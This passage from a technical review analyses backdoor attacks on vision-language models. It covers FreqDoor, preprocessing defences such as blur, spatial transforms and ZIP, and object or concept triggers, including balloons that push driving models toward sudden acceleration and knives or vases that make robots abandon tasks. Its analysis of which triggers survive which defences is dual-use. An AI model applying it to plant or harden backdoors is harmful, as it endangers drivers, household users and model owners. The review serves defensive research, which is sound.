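| InstructBLIP | 64.0% | 59.1% | 75.9% | 75.4% |
| LLaVA | 53.2% | 51.6% | 8.5% | 9.8% |

The paper also reports retention, the ASR after the change divided by the ASR before it. LLaVA on COCO has the highest retention under JPEG compression, 94.7%, but only because its ASR started at 54.5%. After compression, the six ASRs range from 51.6% for LLaVA on COCO to 64.0%, so more than half of the triggered pictures still activate the backdoor in every case.

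Blur reduced LLaVA's ASR on Flickr8k from 98.4% to 8.5%. This is puzzling because blur mainly removes fine detail, and the low band alone activated LLaVA's backdoor as often as the full trigger did. The blur may have been strong enough to affect the low frequencies too. Alternatively, the trigger may have survived, but LLaVA's encoder represented the blurred photograph so differently that the projector no longer responded to the trigger. Blurring pictures before adding the trigger, instead of afterwards, would help distinguish these explanations.

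The abstract describes the attack as effective "under common image preprocessing". That is fair for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, where JPEG compression and blur cause a loss of 8 to 38 points, but wrong for LLaVA under blur. The paper doesn't give the JPEG quality or the size of the blur, so other researchers can't tell how severe the tests were or repeat them exactly. It also doesn't test resizing or cropping.

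### Copied comparisons and detector results

Prodhan and colleagues compare FreqDoor with seven other attacks on BLIP-2, including BadNets, Blended and VLOOD. They almost certainly copied the results for those seven rather than rerunning the attacks. Their BadNets entry, for example, matches Lyu's thesis on ASR (99.9% on Flickr8k and 99.2% on COCO), on the false-alarm rate on COCO (32.8%), and on every digit of the caption scores. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce all of these numbers.

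Lyu trained the copied attacks on one dataset and tested them on another, while FreqDoor was trained and tested on both Flickr8k and COCO, so the results are not directly comparable. FreqDoor should have had the easier task on COCO, yet its 89.3% is below BadNets' 99.2%. The caption scores are not comparable either. On METEOR, which measures agreement with human captions, the FreqDoor version of BLIP-2 scores 0.536 for clean Flickr8k pictures and the VLOOD version scores 0.306, although their scores on a related measure, ROUGE-L, are similar. The two groups probably calculated METEOR differently.

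In the copied results, Blended has an ASR of 100%, but its captions score far lower than BadNets' once the attacker's text is removed. Shadowcast, an attack with a different trigger, has exactly the same scores as Blended on four caption measures in Lyu's results for Flickr8k, so both models may have given one fixed caption for every triggered picture. If so, the low scores reflect how the models were trained, not whether the cartoon hid the photograph from the encoder.

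FreqDoor's resistance to detection also varies by model. Prodhan and colleagues tested three detectors, each set to flag about 5% of clean inputs. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers among a model's internal features, caught 12.2% of triggered inputs in BLIP-2, 4.4% in InstructBLIP and 7.6% in LLaVA. STRIP, which overlays other pictures on the input and checks whether the output stays unusually stable, caught 60.0% in BLIP-2 and 50.6% in InstructBLIP. It was useless in LLaVA, where it flagged 53.1% of clean inputs and only 34.4% of triggered ones.

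Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between activations, caught 57.6% in BLIP-2, 21.6% in InstructBLIP and 5.0% in LLaVA. Its BLIP-2 result contains a contradiction. The paper gives an AUROC of 0.990, a summary of detection across all thresholds in which 1 is perfect. A detector that catches 57.6% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate can reach at most

$$0.05\times0.576+0.95\times1=0.979.$$

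If the two figures come from the same scores, at least one is wrong. The paper's caption results have a similar discrepancy: BLIP-2's BLEU score on clean Flickr8k pictures is 0.134 in the text and 0.342 in the table. Neither problem directly affects the ASRs, but both are reasons to wait for an independent replication.

### Other invisible triggers

Prodhan and colleagues describe frequency triggers in generative VLMs as largely unexplored, although *BackdoorVLM* had already tested SIG's stripes and the OpenFlamingo study had tested its LowFrequency trigger. FreqDoor is the first of the three to vary the strength and frequency band of a single trigger.

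Much of the other work on image triggers for VLMs uses learned patterns instead. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) surveys designs that optimise a trigger against a pretrained CLIP encoder, optimise it before planting the backdoor in the vision encoder, or generate a different pattern for each input. An attacker can tune these patterns to greatly change the encoder's features. BadNets' squares and SIG's stripes were not designed to do this, so success with a learned pattern is weak evidence that these older classifier triggers would work in the same model.

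## Tests that alter the triggered image after training

Even after a model has learned a trigger, the backdoor may fail if someone changes the picture before the model processes it. Defenders can use this, because flipping or blurring a picture takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the trigger. Such changes worked very well against early classifier backdoors but have worked much less well against VLM backdoors. However, some of the highest attack success rates come from models that probably gave the attacker's answer to clean pictures too.

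### How small shifts broke classifier triggers

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. A quarter of the training images carried a 3-pixel square in the bottom right corner. With the square in the same place at test time, the ASR was 100%. Moving it by two or three pixels brought the ASR below 50%. (Yiming Li, the first author, also worked on ISSBA.)

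The group used this weakness to build a defence that transforms every picture before classification. Flip mirrors the picture from left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks it by a few pixels and pads it back to full size with black borders of random width. An attacker can counter the defence by applying the same transforms at random during training. The table gives the ASR for ResNet-34, one of the two networks they tested.

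| Trigger | Trained with transforms? | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | no | 100.0% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Square | yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Faint square | no | 100.0% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Faint square | yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Symmetrical pattern | no | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |
| Symmetrical pattern | yes | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

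Shrinking pictures by 4 pixels lowered accuracy on clean ones by about three points. Flipping failed only against the pattern that looks the same in a mirror. Every attack worked again when the attacker trained with the transforms, but only within the range used in training. When the defender shrank pictures by more than the 4 pixels the attacker had prepared for, the ASR dropped sharply again.

Li and colleagues call the faint square "Blended", but it covers only nine pixels, so its results can't be used to predict those for an overlay like Hello Kitty. They did test one trigger that covers the whole picture, a noise pattern computed to mislead the network. Flipping the image cut that trigger's ASR from 100% to 0.7%, and shrinking the image by 4 pixels cut it to 6.2%.

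Changes that left the trigger in place did little to lower the ASR. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels pushed accuracy on clean pictures below 50%, yet the ASR stayed at 99.5% or higher for all three triggers in the table. Shifts in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation left the ASR above 92%. These classifiers had learned a pattern at a particular position, and they still detected it after considerable damage as long as it stayed there.

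In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, a shorter account of the same work, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) printed some triggered pictures and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed on these photographs, but the one trained with transforms succeeded on all of them.

### Five defences against six attacks on LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues tested whether defences of this kind protect VLMs. They tuned the adapter of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned, for each of six attacks on two question sets and two caption sets. BadNet uses the 30-pixel corner patch, Blended uses Hello Kitty at a ratio of 0.2, and WaNet uses the fine jitter rather than the original warp. TrojVLM and VLOOD also use patches here. As in Yang and colleagues' tests, these two attacks add the attacker's sentence to a normal answer, while the other four replace the answer with it.

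The researchers tried five ways of cleaning a picture:

- Blur mixes a heavily blurred copy of the picture with the original.
- The spatial transform, which they took from Li's group and extended, mirrors the picture, shrinks and pads it, and rotates it by a random angle.
- BDMAE hides parts of the picture, has a neural network fill them in, and replaces regions where the filled-in version differs suspiciously from the original.
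- SampDetox adds light noise everywhere and heavy noise where it suspects a trigger, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by denoising.
- ZIP degrades the picture, for example by blurring it and removing colour, and has a diffusion model restore the lost content.

The first table shows the ASR in percent on VQAv2 questions. Parentheses give the score for answers to clean pictures after the same defence.

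| Attack | No defence | Blur | Spatial | BDMAE | SampDetox | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 (62.9) | 100.0 (59.0) | 82.8 (56.5) | 88.3 (29.3) | 94.5 (61.6) | 80.5 (59.4) |
| Blended | 100.0 (67.1) | 100.0 (41.0) | 97.7 (55.1) | 100.0 (26.8) | 98.8 (65.0) | 84.8 (64.1) |
| ISSBA | 98.8 (65.5) | 98.4 (61.5) | 100.0 (9.4) | 100.0 (36.5) | 98.1 (60.8) | 74.2 (65.5) |
| WaNet | 100.0 (68.1) | 99.2 (27.5) | 92.6 (12.2) | 99.2 (5.7) | 95.3 (63.0) | 7.0 (66.2) |
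| TrojVLM | 100.0 (68.4) | 100.0 (67.7) | 89.8 (62.8) | 80.9 (62.5) | 98.4 (68.4) | 85.9 (66.2) |
| VLOOD | 100.0 (53.7) | 100.0 (67.3) | 93.4 (63.0) | 86.3 (61.2) | 99.6 (67.6) | 95.3 (63.2) |

The second table gives the results for COCO captions. The clean score here is CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100.

| Attack | No defence | Blur | Spatial | BDMAE | SampDetox | ZIP |
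|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.2 (135.7) | 84.8 (140.9) | 31.3 (130.6) | 27.0 (128.8) | 40.6 (138.5) | 34.3 (125.8) |
| Blended | 99.6 (125.4) | 97.3 (114.4) | 87.5 (129.5) | 96.1 (111.6) | 90.2 (120.3) | 65.2 (117.8) |
| ISSBA | 98.1 (125.1) | 99.6 (122.3) | 43.8 (118.8) | 96.5 (119.4) | 92.6 (118.1) | 54.7 (116.4) |
| WaNet | 98.8 (126.9) | 99.2 (121.7) | 59.4 (115.9) | 98.8 (58.0) | 87.5 (119.0) | 5.9 (119.6) |
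| TrojVLM | 100.0 (126.0) | 98.8 (129.9) | 94.1 (101.7) | 77.7 (112.8) | 96.1 (133.2) | 89.8 (123.5) |
| VLOOD | 100.0 (104.1) | 99.6 (99.4) | 96.9 (72.8) | 85.2 (85.6) | 94.5 (98.3) | 89.5 (101.4) |

Nearly all these ASRs are consistent with a test set of 256 images, so a difference of a few percentage points in the middle of the range may be due to chance.

The cartoon blend was the most robust, with an ASR of at least 84.8% in 19 of 20 tests across the four datasets and five defences. It still worked after mirroring, shrinking and rotation, the kinds of change that made the classifier triggers fail.

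WaNet did worst against ZIP. Its ASR was 2.0% to 7.0% on the four datasets, and the clean score fell by 2 to 10 points. This is probably because the jitter exists only in fine detail, and ZIP uses a diffusion model to redraw that detail.

For the BadNet patch, the task mattered more than the defence. The spatial transform left an ASR of 82.8% for questions and 31.3% for captions, and BDMAE, SampDetox and ZIP show similar gaps. Most of the difference probably comes from what the adapter learned in training, because VQAv2 and the caption set both use COCO photographs and the encoder was frozen, so an altered patch should produce much the same features in both. The other patch attacks were also inconsistent. After the spatial transform, TrojVLM and VLOOD stayed above 94% on COCO but fell to 34.7% and 13.3% on Flickr8k, where the BadNet patch kept 70.3%.

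Zhang and colleagues use these results to argue for their own defence, CleanSight, which discards suspicious visual tokens inside the language model without changing the image's pixels. CleanSight brought the ASR below 5% for every attack and dataset in this comparison.

### High success rates without a trigger

Some of the highest ASRs come with very low clean scores. With the spatial transform, ISSBA had an ASR of 100% on VQAv2, but the score on clean pictures fell from 65.5 to 9.4. Zhang and colleagues examined such drops and found that the backdoored model often gave the attacker's answer to clean pictures too. They mention this in the text but do not include a table of false-alarm rates.

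False alarms change what an ASR of 100% means. If a model gives the attacker's answer to almost any rotated picture, the test can't reveal whether ISSBA's hidden code survived the rotation. (The defence is still useless to the owner of the model, who gets the attacker's sentence either way.)

The training data may explain the false alarms. Half the examples had the attacker's answer, and the clean half contained no blurred or rotated pictures. A model trained this way could learn to treat any image that looks slightly processed as triggered. WaNet and ISSBA would encourage this most, since their only visible traces are small disturbances in texture. Their clean scores also fell furthest under the spatial transform on VQAv2.

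The COCO results are easier to trust because most of their clean scores stayed close to the original level. On COCO, the spatial transform cut the ASR by about 68 points for the patch, 54 for ISSBA and 39 for WaNet, and lowered CIDEr by no more than 11 points. Zhang and colleagues' claim that VLM backdoors are largely insensitive to pixel changes is fair for the cartoon blend but wrong for WaNet under ZIP. For the patch, it holds on questions but not on COCO captions.

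### How strong the changes were

The blur test was milder than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues compute

$$x' = 0.3\,x + 0.7\,B_r(x), \qquad r = 0.7\times0.06\times\min(H,W),$$

where $B_r$ is a Gaussian blur of radius $r$, and $H$ and $W$ are the picture's height and width. For the 640 by 480 example photograph the radius is about 20 pixels, enough to wipe out nearly all detail. But the formula then adds back 30% of the sharp original. A pattern with frequency $f$, in cycles per pixel, keeps a share of its strength equal to

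$$0.3 + 0.7\,e^{-2\pi^2 r^2 f^2},$$

which never falls below 30%. If the edge of a patch stands out from the photograph by 100 levels, a sharp step of 30 levels remains after the blur. The fine jitter of WaNet also keeps 30% of its strength, and so does the photograph's own detail, so the jitter is no weaker relative to its surroundings. An ASR near 100% after this treatment means that the model recognises a faded trigger, which is a lower bar than recognising a blurred one.

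This may partly explain why FreqDoor's ASR on LLaVA fell below 10% under blur while most of the attacks here hardly changed. An ordinary Gaussian blur does not add back any sharp detail. Prodhan and colleagues give no caption scores for the blurred pictures, so LLaVA may also have become unable to describe them properly. The two studies also used different versions of LLaVA. Both used a high share of poisoned data, so that can't explain much of the difference.

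The spatial transform, by contrast, was severe, with a random rotation of up to 126 degrees in either direction. The paper doesn't state how far the transform shrank the picture, which affects both the trigger's size and whether it stays in the frame. If the example photograph shrank to 80% before the rotation, about 45% of the possible angles would move the centre of a corner patch outside the frame. Below 60%, the whole photograph would fit inside the frame at any angle. The patch's ASR of 82.8% on VQAv2 is hard to reconcile with losing the patch that often, so the pictures probably shrank to less than 80%.

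None of the five defences crops the picture, which is a significant gap because BadNet's patch always sits in the upper left corner. Trimming 5% from each side of the example photograph would remove 32 columns on the left, including the 30-pixel patch, while the blended cartoon would lose only its margins. A light crop might have distinguished the patch from the blend more clearly than anything in the two tables, and defenders could apply it without a diffusion model.

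The comparison also leaves out shrinking on its own and JPEG compression. Each method appears in the main tables at a single strength, and an attack's success at that strength is weak evidence about stronger settings. The researchers used only one component of BDMAE, because the rest depends on a classifier's labels.

### The comparison with CLIP

To support their claim, Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they applied the spatial transform at increasing intensity to triggered images, using a backdoored LLaVA and a CLIP model trained from scratch on poisoned data. CLIP's ASR fell far more than LLaVA's, which changed only slightly. They plot the curves but give no values in the text. They conclude that a VLM backdoor works through the language model's attention to the image and does not depend on the trigger's low-level features.

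The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the two models differ in almost everything. Training from scratch let the poisoned CLIP develop detectors for one exact pattern, but LLaVA's encoder was frozen and couldn't develop new ones. It had already learned to recognise things at many sizes and positions, so it may represent a patch similarly before and after a modest shift. This would make the trigger more robust regardless of how the language model's attention processes it.

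A fairer test would freeze a clean, pretrained CLIP and train one small layer on the same poisoned pictures. If that classifier also resisted the transform, the frozen encoder would be the main reason. The paper's appendix describes the VLMs but not how the poisoned CLIP was trained, so its poisoning rate and image size may also differ from those of the VLMs.

*BadToken* (2025) provides some indirect evidence, because its attack trains LLaVA-1.5's encoder along with the rest of the model. One version swaps "dog" for "cat" in captions, and the other adds a sentence with a malicious link. The table shows the ASR before and after ZIP, with the rate for clean pictures in parentheses. Each figure comes from 100 pictures.

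| Trigger | Swap, before | Swap, after ZIP | Added sentence, before | Added sentence, after ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99% (3%) | 66% (2%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (1%) |
| Logo, 30 pixels | 98% (1%) | 22% (4%) | 100% (0%) | 35% (0%) |
| Watermark | 94% (2%) | 39% (4%) | 96% (5%) | 37% (1%) |
| Faint noise | 80% (56%) | 71% (73%) | 41% (35%) | 35% (37%) |

With a trained encoder, the patch did better after ZIP than Zhang's patch on COCO captions, which had an ASR of 34.3% with the encoder frozen. This suggests that training the encoder doesn't in itself make triggers fragile. The logo and watermark lost much more than the patch, even though all three attacks trained the same parts of the model. ZIP's settings may differ between the two papers, but the trigger's design and the attacker's goal seem to matter at least as much as whether the encoder was frozen.

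The noise results show why false alarms belong in the table. *BadToken* describes the noise trigger as robust to ZIP because its ASR for the swap fell only from 80% to 71%. After ZIP, however, the model made the same swap on 73% of clean pictures, so the trigger no longer made the swap more likely.

### Whether heavy poisoning makes triggers sturdier

A model trained on 1,500 triggered pictures might tolerate more damage to the trigger than one trained on 50. Zhang and colleagues also trained LLaVA at lower poisoning rates, which allows a partial check. The counts below assume that the training set stayed at 3,000 examples.

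| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | Patch | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 300 | 98.8% | 92.6% | 37.1% |
| 1% | 30 | 100% | 87.5% | 57.0% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They used these models only to test CleanSight, not blur, rotation or ZIP. It is therefore unknown whether a backdoor learned from 30 examples resists pixel changes as well as one learned from 1,500.

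The classifier experiments suggest that heavy poisoning doesn't guarantee robustness. Li's group poisoned a quarter of their training data, and a shift of two or three pixels still disabled the square. Extra copies of a trigger in one fixed position mostly teach a model that position. The greater danger at 50% is that the attacker's answer becomes the most common one in the training set, so the model may give it for unfamiliar kinds of picture. That would raise the ASR after a defence without making the trigger more robust.

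The low-rate results also complicate the ranking from the earlier comparisons, in which LLaVA-1.5 could not learn a small patch from 200 to 250 poisoned examples. Here, about 30 poisoned examples were enough for an ASR of 100%, and the patch did better than the blend. This patch may have been easier to learn because it stayed in the same position, was larger than Zhong's white square, and always led to the same short sentence. There were also far fewer clean examples to dilute the poisoned ones. The ASR for ISSBA was higher at 1% than at 10%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

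### Other models, screenshots and JPEG compression

ZIP gave very different results when Zhang and colleagues applied it to other VLMs on VQAv2. Their table covers three triggers, all with an ASR above 91% before the defence:

| Model | Patch | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, tuned with LoRA | 81.6% | 74.6% | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 86.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.1% | 91.0% | 55.1% |
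| InstructBLIP 7B | 28.3% | 19.6% | 12.9% |

InstructBLIP lost most of its backdoor, but its clean score also fell by 9 to 14 points. Its small input size or its compressed visual tokens could leave a damaged trigger too weak to detect. FreqDoor showed the opposite pattern under blur, with the backdoor surviving better in InstructBLIP than in LLaVA. Neither model is therefore more robust in general, and a result for one trigger and one defence can't be assumed to hold for another pair.

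At least one paper has tested rescaling directly, on agents that operate software by looking at screenshots. *VisualTrap* (2025) plants a backdoor in the part of such an agent that locates buttons and other items on the screen, using a small square of Gaussian noise as the trigger. Greatly increasing the screenshot's resolution lowered the ASR more than shrinking the trigger did. *VisualTrap* attributes this to the resizing, which alters the noise pattern itself. Making the noise stronger or weaker had little effect. The sensitivity to rescaling is a practical weakness for an attacker, who may not know what size of screen the agent will see.

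JPEG compression seems to matter less when the trigger is an object. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) studies a vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and instructions into robot movements. Under strong compression (a quality setting of 20%) or heavy Gaussian noise, the ASR stayed at 87% or higher, and the robot still completed about 91% to 95% of its tasks when the trigger was absent. The paper attributes this to the object's meaning, which survives the loss of fine detail. Compression and noise also leave the object's position and size unchanged, so cropping or rescaling the image would be a stricter test of that explanation.

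## Tests with objects and concepts as triggers

An ordinary object should survive preprocessing better than a pixel pattern for two reasons. It is usually larger, so more of it remains after the image is shrunk. The encoder also already represents it, because CLIP learned from captions that mention balloons, dogs and knives. The experiments support the second reason better than the first. They also show that ordinary objects appear in pictures by chance, a problem for the attacker that a white square doesn't have.

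### How large an object is at the encoder

The size advantage depends on distance. If a camera has a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object of width $W$ at distance $d$ appears about $fW/d$ pixels wide. After a resize by the factor $r$, its width is

$$w=\frac{r f W}{d}.$$

nuScenes, a collection of driving pictures, is a useful example. Its front-camera pictures measure 1,600 by 900 pixels, with a focal length of about 1,270 pixels. Padding them for LLaVA-1.5 gives $r=336/1600=0.21$. CLIP's crop gives $r=336/900=0.37$ but removes 350 columns from each side, or 44% of the picture. The table gives calculated sizes in pixels.

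| Distance | 30 cm balloon, padded | 30 cm balloon, cropped | 70 cm cone (height), padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 16 | 28 | 37 |
| 10 m | 8 | 14 | 19 |
| 20 m | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 40 m | 2 | 4 | 5 |

With padding, a balloon 10 metres away covers only about a quarter of one encoder square. It is smaller than the 20-pixel corner patch on a COCO photograph, which is 10.5 pixels a side when it reaches LLaVA-1.5. Cropping keeps the balloon larger but may remove it if the person holding it is at the roadside.

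### Balloons and cones in driving pictures

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests five objects as triggers for VLMs that advise a self-driving car. In the paper's attack, BadVLMDriver, the model recommends sudden braking or acceleration when the object appears in the image.

The researchers took 3,000 nuScenes pictures and used an image-editing model to add the trigger object, such as a balloon, to each one, and a language model to rewrite the driving advice. Training paired each edited picture with a "replay", the unedited original with its normal advice. For testing, they edited another 1,000 nuScenes pictures the same way. The table gives the ASR in percent, with the rate of dangerous advice on the unedited pictures in parentheses.

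| Model and advice | Traffic cone | Balloon | Football | Rose | Fire hydrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, brake | 89.3 (3.7) | 80.4 (0.3) | 70.5 (1.1) | 67.6 (1.9) | 65.3 (0.9) |
| LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | 87.6 (1.6) | 89.5 (1.1) | 65.2 (0.5) | 70.1 (1.8) | 57.8 (2.1) |
| MiniGPT-4, brake | 74.2 (2.4) | 71.0 (2.9) | 67.4 (3.5) | 57.1 (2.6) | 65.2 (2.3) |
| MiniGPT-4, accelerate | 66.8 (0.0) | 78.7 (0.0) | 66.4 (0.2) | 60.7 (0.3) | 64.7 (0.0) |

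A fire hydrant is about as tall as a traffic cone but has the lowest ASR in LLaVA-1.5, so size alone doesn't explain the ranking. The editing model may have drawn some objects less reliably than others, and any picture missing the hydrant would count as a failed attack. Small differences also mean little, since Ni and colleagues report two figures for the balloon with acceleration in LLaVA-1.5, 89.5% and 83.3%.

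LLaVA-1.5 could have learned to detect traces of editing instead of the object, since an image-editing model tends to alter the whole picture slightly. The unedited test pictures can't rule this out, because they contain neither the object nor traces of editing.

Real photographs can. The researchers took or collected 100 pictures of people holding red balloons, and the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of them. There were no drawn-in balloons to give the trigger away, so the model must have learned something about the object itself. (Real objects are not always this reliable, as Chen and colleagues found with sunglasses.)

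Ni and colleagues varied the distance in their photographs and show successes at several distances and a failure in a street crowded with bicycles. They don't break down the ASR by distance or apparent size, so the effect of distance remains unmeasured. The 92% ASR therefore can't be applied to a balloon 20 metres away, which by the calculation would be about four pixels in LLaVA-1.5's input.

### Why the unedited copies matter

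Ni and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 without some parts of their method. One version used the same sentence for every dangerous answer, and another left out the replays. The false-activation rate is again in parentheses.

| Object and advice | Varied answers and replays | Fixed answer and replays | Varied answers, no replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, brake | 70.5 (1.1) | 95.0 (64.7) | 100 (100) |
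| Football, accelerate | 65.2 (0.5) | 97.3 (82.7) | 100 (100) |
| Balloon, brake | 80.4 (0.3) | 96.2 (34.9) | 98.4 (96.3) |
| Balloon, accelerate | 83.3 (0.3) | 96.1 (37.6) | 99.9 (99.9) |

Without replays, the attack success rate (ASR) looks perfect, but the model gives the dangerous advice whether or not the image contains a football. Using the fixed answer also raises the ASR but makes the football less useful as a trigger. When the attack's goal is braking, adding the football raises the rate of the target response by 69 points under the full method, but by only 30 with the fixed answer.

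Ni and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the fixed answer, which may also explain the false alarms in other heavily poisoned models.

### Concepts already in the photograph

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* avoids editing pictures. The attacker picks a concept, such as "dog", and changes the captions of training photographs that already show it. A small classifier attached to the VLM's vision encoder gives every image $I$ a concept strength $g(I)$ between 0 and 1, and the trigger is present when

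$$g(I)\ge\alpha.$$

The researchers set the threshold $\alpha$ so that 1% of the training examples exceed it. This makes the trigger narrower than "a dog is in the picture". Dogs are among the most common subjects in Flickr8k, so most dog photographs fall below the threshold and keep their normal captions. The model has to distinguish the strongest examples of a dog from ordinary dog photographs.

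With BLIP-2 on Flickr8k, the ASR was 100% for the triggers ball, snow, water, dirt and sidewalk, 83.0% for dog, 75% for man and 70% for grass. The ASR varied more for less concrete concepts, from 100% for yellow to 51.5% for gray and 35.7% for curved. Some concepts worked less well on another dataset. A model trained on Flickr8k with "man" as the trigger had an ASR of 87.0% on Flickr30k but 45.2% on COCO.

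These percentages come from very few pictures. Flickr8k has 1,000 test images, so a 1% threshold would select about ten. The ASR of 85.7% for "woman" is consistent with six successes in seven attempts. Most differences between concepts are therefore too uncertain to interpret.

The attack also depends on how heavily training weights the poisoned examples. The training loss adds the average loss on clean examples to $\gamma$ times the average loss on poisoned ones. As written, this formula gives the poisoned 1% as much total weight as the other 99% when $\gamma=1$. In LLaVA, the ASR was still 0% at that setting. It rose to 33% at $\gamma=10$, 67% at 100 and 100% at 1,000. Three test pictures would be enough to produce all four values, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the attack does seem to need a high weight. An attacker who can only plant captions on the web cannot control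 $\gamma$.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a false-activation rate for pictures below the threshold. The attacker's phrase might appear for many pictures of ordinary dogs, and the ASR would not show it. On clean COCO pictures, the attack lowers LLaVA's CIDEr caption score from 137.8 to 118.0, while the patch attack lowers it to 134.8. Unwanted phrases could cause part of the larger drop, but so could generally worse captions.

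The researchers also passed test pictures through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and redraws it. They report that every pixel trigger failed while the concept trigger kept working, as one would expect if the redrawn picture still shows a recognisable dog. The comparison needs a control, though, because a model that added the phrase to every redrawn picture would look equally robust.

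### A mismatch between picture and question

BadSem, an attack by Zhong and colleagues, is triggered by a mismatch between the picture and the text, so neither contains the trigger on its own. For example, given a photograph of a cat wearing a tie, the backdoored model answers "green" when asked the colour of the cat's tie, but "Bomb" when asked about the dog's tie.

An object trigger activates whenever the object is visible, whatever the user asks. In BadSem, the trigger is a mismatch between the image and the question, so a picture of a cat has no effect if the question describes the cat correctly. Image preprocessing doesn't change the question's wording, and the trigger only requires the encoder to preserve enough of the picture to tell a cat from a dog or red from white.

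The researchers created mismatches by changing the question or editing the picture, again using 250 poisoned examples. The ranges below cover four models and two question sets.

| Mismatch | Changed question, ASR | Edited picture, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99.7% to 100.0% | 92.3% to 98.6% |
| Object | 99.2% to 99.9% | 91.0% to 98.4% |

This ASR is more generous than the usual one. Each test item can have several possible mismatches, and the item counts as a success if at least one of them works. If each mismatch worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, an item with three of them would succeed with probability

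$$1-(1-0.6)^3=93.6\%.$$

Zhong and colleagues also calculate the success rate for each individual attempt, but they plot it for only some of the attacks.

As with the driving pictures, a model trained on edited images could have learned the traces of editing. The researchers took models trained on replaced objects and tested them on unedited pictures with mismatched questions. The ASR was 93.4% to 99.6%, so these models had learned the mismatch. Models trained on recoloured objects had a lower ASR on GQA, where three of the four fell to between 40% and 71%, so those three may have relied partly on the recolouring.

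Models trained on colour mismatches and tested on object mismatches, or the reverse, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.8% to 20.8%, so they did not learn to recognise mismatches in general.

When pictures and questions matched, false activation was rare for objects, at 0.0% to 1.1% with 100 poisoned examples, but it reached 6.8% for colours in LLaVA-1.5. In a related test, adding more matching examples to the training data reduced LLaVA-1.5's rate from over 4% to under 0.5%. These rates exclude questions that misdescribe the picture. People often make such mistakes, for example by asking about a "blue" shirt that is green, and each one could activate the backdoor as the attacker designed it to.

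### Robots that see the trigger from many angles

*BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested trigger objects that a household robot might see from the front, from above or half hidden behind a chair. The tests used two simulated homes, with a knife as the trigger in one and a vase in the other. When the robot saw the trigger, it was supposed to abandon its task and put the knife on the sofa or drop the vase on the floor.

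The researchers first fine-tuned the VLM controlling the robot on a mixture of normal and malicious behaviour. They then trained it on pairs of views of the same scene, one with the object and one without, to prefer a different action for each. The table gives the ASR, with the false-activation rate in scenes without the object in parentheses.

| Model | Object | Ordinary fine-tuning | With paired scenes |
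|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Knife | 47.6% (7.0%) | 77.9% (0.0%) |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Vase | 40.2% (22.5%) | 59.2% (0.0%) |
| InternVL3 8B | Knife | 46.5% (50.0%) | 74.1% (0.0%) |
| InternVL3 8B | Vase | 69.0% (81.3%) | 80.8% (0.0%) |
| GPT-4o | Knife | 32.4% (10.0%) | not tested |
| GPT-4o | Vase | 55.8% (19.5%) | not tested |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the vase backdoor in InternVL3 activated in 81.3% of scenes that had no vase. The paired scenes reduced this to 0.0%, much as the replays reduced false activations in Ni's driving models. Because each test used only 100 scenes, the true rate could still be above zero. A true rate of 3% would produce no false activations in about one such test out of 20.

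The ASR here understates how often the robot detects the object, because success also requires it to finish the malicious task, which takes nine steps on average. When Qwen2-VL 7B learned only from the paired scenes, it recognised when to activate almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.993 (a measure that combines missed and false activations, where 1 is perfect). But it completed the attack only 58.1% of the time, because the robot detected the knife but often failed to pick it up or carry it to the sofa.

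Unfamiliar backgrounds did little to weaken the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues placed knives in bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways, where no knife had appeared in training. The backdoor activated 92.3% of the time across 27 tasks.

In the vase tests, most failures occurred because the backdoor did not activate, and Zhan and colleagues name small or obstructed vases as one cause. They do not break down the rates by the vase's apparent size, its angle or how much of it was visible. The tests in simulated homes show that a backdoor can work as the viewpoint changes, but they do not show how much of a vase must be visible.

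### Objects and patches in the same model

The concept study also trained patch and cartoon backdoors in the same two VLMs. The concept in these main results appears to be "dog". The last two rows use OK-VQA questions.

| Model and test set | White patch | Cartoon blend | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, Flickr8k | 99.6% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 81.8% | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| LLaVA, COCO | 55.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
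| BLIP-2, Flickr8k | 70.9% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| BLIP-2, Flickr30k | 92.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BLIP-2, COCO | 94.7% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| LLaVA, questions | 71.5% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| BLIP-2, questions | 72.9% | 98.4% | 82.4% |

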